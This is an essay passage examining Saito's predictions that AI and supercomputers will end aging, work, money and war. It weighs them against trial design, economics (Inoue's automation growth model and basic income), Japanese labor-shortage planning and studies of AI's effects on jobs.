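A faster computer can't shorten the time it takes people to age. Suppose 70-year-old volunteers join a five-year trial in which half take a drug and half take a placebo, and that 1.3 percent of people their age die in a year, with the risk doubling every eight years, which is close to the usual pattern. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, the trial needs about 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln *r*)² deaths, where *r* is the death rate on the drug divided by the rate on the placebo.

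| Effect of the drug | *r* over five years | Deaths needed | Volunteers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops aging completely | 0.80 | about 620 | about 8,500 |
| Slows aging by 20 percent | 0.955 | about 15,000 | about 190,000 |

A complete halt would therefore show up fairly soon, in a trial of a size that drug companies already run. Partial success is much more likely, but it would be very hard to detect from deaths alone. Trials can also count new cases of disease, which are more common than deaths. The planners of TAME, an American trial of the diabetes drug metformin, want to do this with about 3,000 people over six years, but in 2025 they were still short of money.

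The other way to save time is to measure something that changes sooner. Osaka University's *New AI model reveals your true biological age* (2025) presents a model that estimates biological age from five drops of blood. An epigenetic clock could in principle show within months whether a drug works. But OIST's *Applied research on aging and age-related disease markers* notes that nobody has yet established an objective index of biological aging, and the clocks don't always agree. Bischoff-Ferrari, Gängler, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) tested omega-3 supplements on 777 older people for three years and found that three clocks slowed by about three or four months in total, while a fourth did not.

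A clock may also change for reasons unrelated to health. The gene at fault in Kabuki syndrome affects the packaging of DNA, so it might alter the chemical tags directly. Nobody has shown that people with the syndrome live longer. Doctors have been misled by a marker before. In the 1980s they gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats died more often. Echt, Liebson, Mitchell and colleagues (1991) reported a placebo-controlled trial of two such drugs, in which 63 patients died on the drugs and 26 died on placebo, in groups of about the same size.

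Optimists think AI will shorten all this. In FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz discusses AI that finds patterns in biological data, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, a process close to Saito's loop. *Artificial intelligence in life extension* calls the search for biomarkers of aging one of the most promising uses of present-day AI. Some optimists expect "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. That would differ sharply from past gains. By Ramge's figures for the United States in *The End of Aging as We Know It*, life expectancy rose from about 40 in the late 19th century to about 80 now, or roughly 0.3 years per year, and most of the gain came from preventing early deaths.

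The optimists' best argument is that researchers could test new aging clocks without starting another ten-year study. Many finished trials kept blood samples and recorded who later fell ill or died, so researchers could run the clocks on those samples and check whether the treatments that moved a clock also saved lives. AI could help build better clocks for this purpose. But most of those trials tested drugs for particular diseases, such as statins for heart disease. A clock that predicts the benefit of a statin might still be wrong about reprogramming, which changes the chemical tags that the clock measures.

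## The end of work and money

Saito went on from free goods to a different kind of society. In the 2016 article that ゴマボンSHOP reposted, the argument takes only a few sentences:

1. Once food, clothing and housing are free, nobody has to work in order to eat. Saito called this *furō* (不労, "no labor").
2. People no longer need money, so it disappears.
3. Without money, countries have no reason to compete globally.
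4. Wars, conflicts and terrorism over resources or money come to an end.
5. Such a society needs entirely new values, a new basis for dignity and new social foundations.

If necessities became free, people could afford to stop working, but someone or something would still have to do the work. Saito expected goods to become free mainly because energy would, but electricity alone can't bathe an elderly patient or repair a reactor. Japan had about 2.15 million long-term care workers in fiscal 2022, and the health ministry expects to need about 2.72 million in fiscal 2040. Even with cheap energy, a society without human labor would need robots that could do such jobs.

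### From free necessities to no money

People also spend money on much more than necessities. In the government's 2024 household survey, Japanese households of two or more people spent an average of about ¥300,000 a month. Food, housing, utilities and clothing made up about 45 percent of that, not counting mortgage repayments. Better technology might make many of the other things cheap, but some would stay scarce.

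Land is the clearest problem for Saito's prediction that money will end. His own housing forecast did not expect plots in prime locations to be free, so people would still need a way to pay for land beside a Tokyo station.

The same problem arises with rare metals, since a kilogram used in a reactor's magnets can't be used for anything else. Robots could provide many personal services, but they could not give everyone a seat at the same singer's concert. Even an exascale computer can run only a limited number of simulations. The American government's INCITE program, which gives researchers free time on its largest supercomputers, has to choose among their proposals.

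INCITE shows that a society can ration things without prices. Lotteries and queues could also do this. But people often want to exchange what they receive, and money makes that easier. R. A. Radford, an economist whom the Germans held prisoner during the Second World War, described an example in *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (1945). The prisoners received roughly equal Red Cross parcels of food and cigarettes without working for them. They soon began trading at prices set in cigarettes, which even non-smokers accepted as payment. Food was short in the camp, unlike in Saito's society. But the prisoners invented money even though their necessities were free, because their tastes differed and there was not enough of everything.

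The outcome also depends on who owns the technology. In Kumon's summary of Saito's forecasts, every household has its own fusion reactor and plant factory, so people would not depend on anyone else for energy or food. If a few companies owned the reactors and factories instead, they could charge for goods that cost almost nothing to make, as software companies already do.

Yuji Ichisugi, an AI researcher at a Japanese national institute, paid more attention to distribution than Saito did when both spoke at a 2015 conference. Dentsu-ho reports his view that intelligent robots would raise the productivity of human labor without limit. He thought this could make humanity infinitely prosperous if governments redistributed wealth properly and people overcame the limits on resources. He also warned that someone might use AI to dominate the world. Saito expected technology to remove scarcity and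 gave no separate account of redistribution. That is a serious omission, because faster computers do not determine how wealth is distributed.

### War, nuclear weapons and national power

Abundance would remove one motive for war, but countries also fight over territory, security and national identity. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though it has some of the world's largest reserves of oil and gas.

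Saito equated national power with supercomputers because he expected them to support a country's energy, necessities and military security. This fits poorly with an end to global competition, since power over other countries matters less when countries don't compete.

The equation has not held so far. Japan had the world's fastest supercomputer in 2011 and again in 2020, but its share of the world economy at market exchange rates fell from about 8 percent to about 6 percent over that period. Saito's other version, with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in place of supercomputers, is more plausible. If AI did most of the work and research, the country with the most capable AI could produce and invent the most. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, partly for military reasons, so it already treats computing as a source of power.

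Saito suggested using AI to develop a virus, presumably a computer virus, that would make a large nuclear arsenal a risk to its owner. He predicted that every country and organization would then give up its nuclear weapons. Malware can damage nuclear equipment. Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, got into an Iranian enrichment plant that had no internet connection and wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges, by the usual estimate.

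Countries would not necessarily disarm. A country that feared such a virus could isolate its weapons further or use simpler electronics. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in part of its nuclear command system until 2019. The country that developed the virus would also have little reason to give up its own arsenal.

The virus might even make nuclear war more likely. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton argued that a country could mistake an intrusion into its command systems for preparation for a nuclear attack. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that nine countries still had about 9,600 warheads in their military stockpiles in January 2025, and nearly all nine were modernizing their arsenals.

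### Inoue's economy without workers

The economist Tomohiro Inoue also expects AI to replace most labor, but he thinks this could leave people destitute. He and Saito discussed the subject in their 2017 book, whose subtitle refers to an "economic singularity" and a "social singularity". The publisher says the book describes the economic policies and social systems of an AI society. Inoue set out the economics separately in *The Second Great Divergence* (Inoue, 2016).

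He starts with the Cobb–Douglas function, which economists often use to describe production:

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

Here Y is a year's output, K is capital (machines, buildings and software), L is labor and A is the level of technology. The number a lies between 0 and 1. In a competitive market it is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, often about one-third.

Labor limits growth in this economy. With a = 1/3, doubling the machines without adding workers multiplies output by only 2^(1/3), a gain of 26 percent. Each additional machine adds less, until all new investment goes to replacing worn-out machines. From then on, output per person grows only if technology improves. Inoue thinks this explains why China, India and postwar Japan grew by 7 or 10 percent a year while they were building up capital, whereas Japan and the United States now grow by 1 or 2 percent.

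If AI replaces labor completely, L drops out and the function becomes Y = AK. Doubling the machines now doubles output, and machines can build more machines. In his 2026 slides, *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方* ("Work in the society of 2050"), Inoue gives the growth rate as

growth = sA(0)e^(gt) − δ + g

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, A(0) is the starting level of technology, g is its yearly growth, t is the number of years and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Technology multiplies the effect of saving, so the growth rate itself keeps rising.

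For example, an economy might have capital worth four years of output, so A(0) = 0.25. People invest 26 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year and technology improves by 1 percent a year. With a fixed number of workers and a = 1/3, this economy grows steadily at g/(1 − a), or 1.5 percent. If AI replaces all the workers overnight and output is initially unchanged, growth becomes 0.26 × 0.25 − 0.05 + 0.01 = 2.5 percent, and then accelerates.

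| Years after the change | Growth with workers | Output with workers | Growth with AI only | Output with AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 100 | 2.5% | 100 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 135 | 3.9% | 189 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 212 | 6.7% | 918 |

Even with complete automation, this economy takes decades to become extraordinarily rich, unless people invest more or AI also speeds up technical progress. Investing 36 percent of output would double the initial growth rate to 5 percent. Goods still don't become free, because people have to set aside part of the output to build machines.

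Before the change, workers earn about 67 of the 100 units of output. Immediately afterwards, they earn nothing, and the owners' yearly return after depreciation rises from about 3 percent to 20 percent.

The model depends heavily on AI replacing all labor. Suppose a tenth of the work still needs people, in fixed proportion to output. Output could then rise only tenfold, even if everyone moved into that work and however many machines there were. Inoue himself expects a small minority of people to still be working in 2050, in creative jobs, management, and personal care and hospitality. He argues that people must keep making important decisions as long as AI might get out of control.

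Land causes a similar problem. Inoue's 2016 paper explains that farming societies stayed poor partly because nobody could produce more land. The formula Y = AK leaves out land and raw materials, so it assumes that Ichisugi's condition about resources is already met.

Inoue also disagrees with Saito about competition between countries. He expects a "second great divergence", in which countries that adopt AGI early pull far ahead, as Europe and North America did with steam power. In the slides he says the early adopters will rule the countries that stagnate.

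### Why Inoue wants a basic income

Inoue does not think every gain in productivity destroys jobs, because people may buy enough more of a cheaper product to keep its makers employed. If AI halves both a product's price and the labor needed per unit, employment stays the same when sales double but falls by 45 percent when sales rise by only 10 percent (1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55). Inoue points out that demand for necessities responds weakly to price, and these are the goods Saito expected to become free.

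In the past, displaced workers moved to other industries, from farms to factories and then to services. 日立製作所's *「人工知能の経済学」視点で考える第4次産業革命*, a report on a lecture series in August 2016, describes Inoue's view that this will stop because robots with AGI could take the new jobs as well. A government could still stimulate spending, but companies might meet the extra demand with more robots.

The unemployed would then have less to spend, so automated factories might be unable to sell what they could make. Inoue warns that this could cause a severe deflationary slump. The slides cite a 2026 scenario from Citrini Research, an American investment research firm, in which output rises while incomes fall.

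His remedy is a basic income, a regular payment to every person regardless of earnings, for example ¥70,000 a month. For about 124 million people, that would cost roughly ¥104 trillion a year, or about a sixth of Japan's GDP in 2024, before any savings on existing benefits. The payment would cover only about 40 percent of what an average person living alone spends. A family of four would get ¥280,000, close to the average household's spending, so the payment could free some people from work but not others. If the economy grew as in the table, the cost would fall to about 2 percent of output after 50 years, and the government could then pay far more.

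Inoue answers Saito's call for a new basis for dignity by saying that people have value because they are alive, whether or not they are useful, and could build their lives around hobbies, housework, children or play. This seems right as an ethical claim, though people who have always taken pride in their jobs may find it hard to live by.

### A government plan for too few workers

While predicting the end of work, Saito was also helping the Japanese government plan for a shortage of workers. He served on a Cabinet Office task force on the country's prospects for 2030. At its first meeting, in October 2016, he spoke about the pre-singularity and the need to reconsider every assumption.

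The task force's final report, *2030年展望と改革タスクフォース報告書* (内閣府, 2017), kept most of the usual assumptions. It projected that Japan's working-age population would fall by 9.35 million between 2015 and 2030, and warned that labor shortages could hold back growth. The task force wanted more women and older people to work, more foreign workers, and longer careers, with AI and robots also easing the shortage. A footnote comes closest to Saito's view, mentioning an opinion that AI and next-generation supercomputers might eventually cut marginal costs sharply and open a frontier nobody could yet imagine.

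According to the minutes of the third meeting, *2030年展望と改革タスクフォース（第３回）* (内閣府, 2016), Saito asked what incentives would persuade reluctant workers to hold several jobs at once. Another member, Noriko Arai, warned that by 2030 Japan could have both labor shortages and unemployment at the same time, because many pupils read too poorly to do work that AI could not. In one of her tests, a quarter of junior high school pupils misread a textbook sentence about which country had invaded Poland.

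The task force predicted the following years more accurately than Saito did. Japan's population aged 15 to 64 fell by about 3.5 million between 2015 and 2024, but the number of people working rose from about 64 million to 67.8 million, as more women and older people took jobs. In 2025 unemployment was about 2.5 percent, and public employment offices had about 1.2 openings for every applicant. In May 2026 the government's economic council still had to plan around labor shortages (Nagahama, *経済財政諮問会議（2026年5月22日）解説*, 2026). A month earlier, its private-sector members had proposed using robots and AI to raise productivity (Nagahama, *経済財政諮問会議（2026年4月27日）解説*, 2026).

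Arai's warning also has some support. Japan has fewer than one opening for each person seeking clerical work, but more than three for each person seeking care work. The national shortage could therefore hide a loss of office jobs to AI.

### AI and jobs so far

The clearest evidence of lost jobs concerns young Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly records from ADP, a large payroll company, covering millions of workers up to July 2025. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared changes in employment within the same firms. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed after generative AI came into wide use. Among older workers, employment in the exposed occupations held steady or grew.

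Comparing jobs within firms helps to rule out the possibility that AI-exposed workers had employers who were doing badly, but it doesn't exclude every other cause. For example, technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and may have cut junior programming jobs for that reason.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of both. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent on either. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time.

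Both findings could be right, because a firm that needs fewer people may stop hiring beginners before it dismisses anyone, and an average across all workers would largely miss that. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory of the AI company Anthropic similarly found no systematic rise in unemployment among American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but tentative signs that fewer young people were getting jobs in those occupations.

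These studies measure the early use of AI tools that did only part of a job, so they can't show what would happen if AI could do nearly all work, the case Inoue models. They also concern people who still need wages, so a young programmer who can't find a job is worse off and has not reached Saito's *furō*.

Cash experiments come closer to testing what people do when they need wages less. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes, Bartik and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. The larger payment reduced labor market participation by about 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Most recipients kept working, but they knew the money would stop after three years, and few could have lived on it alone.
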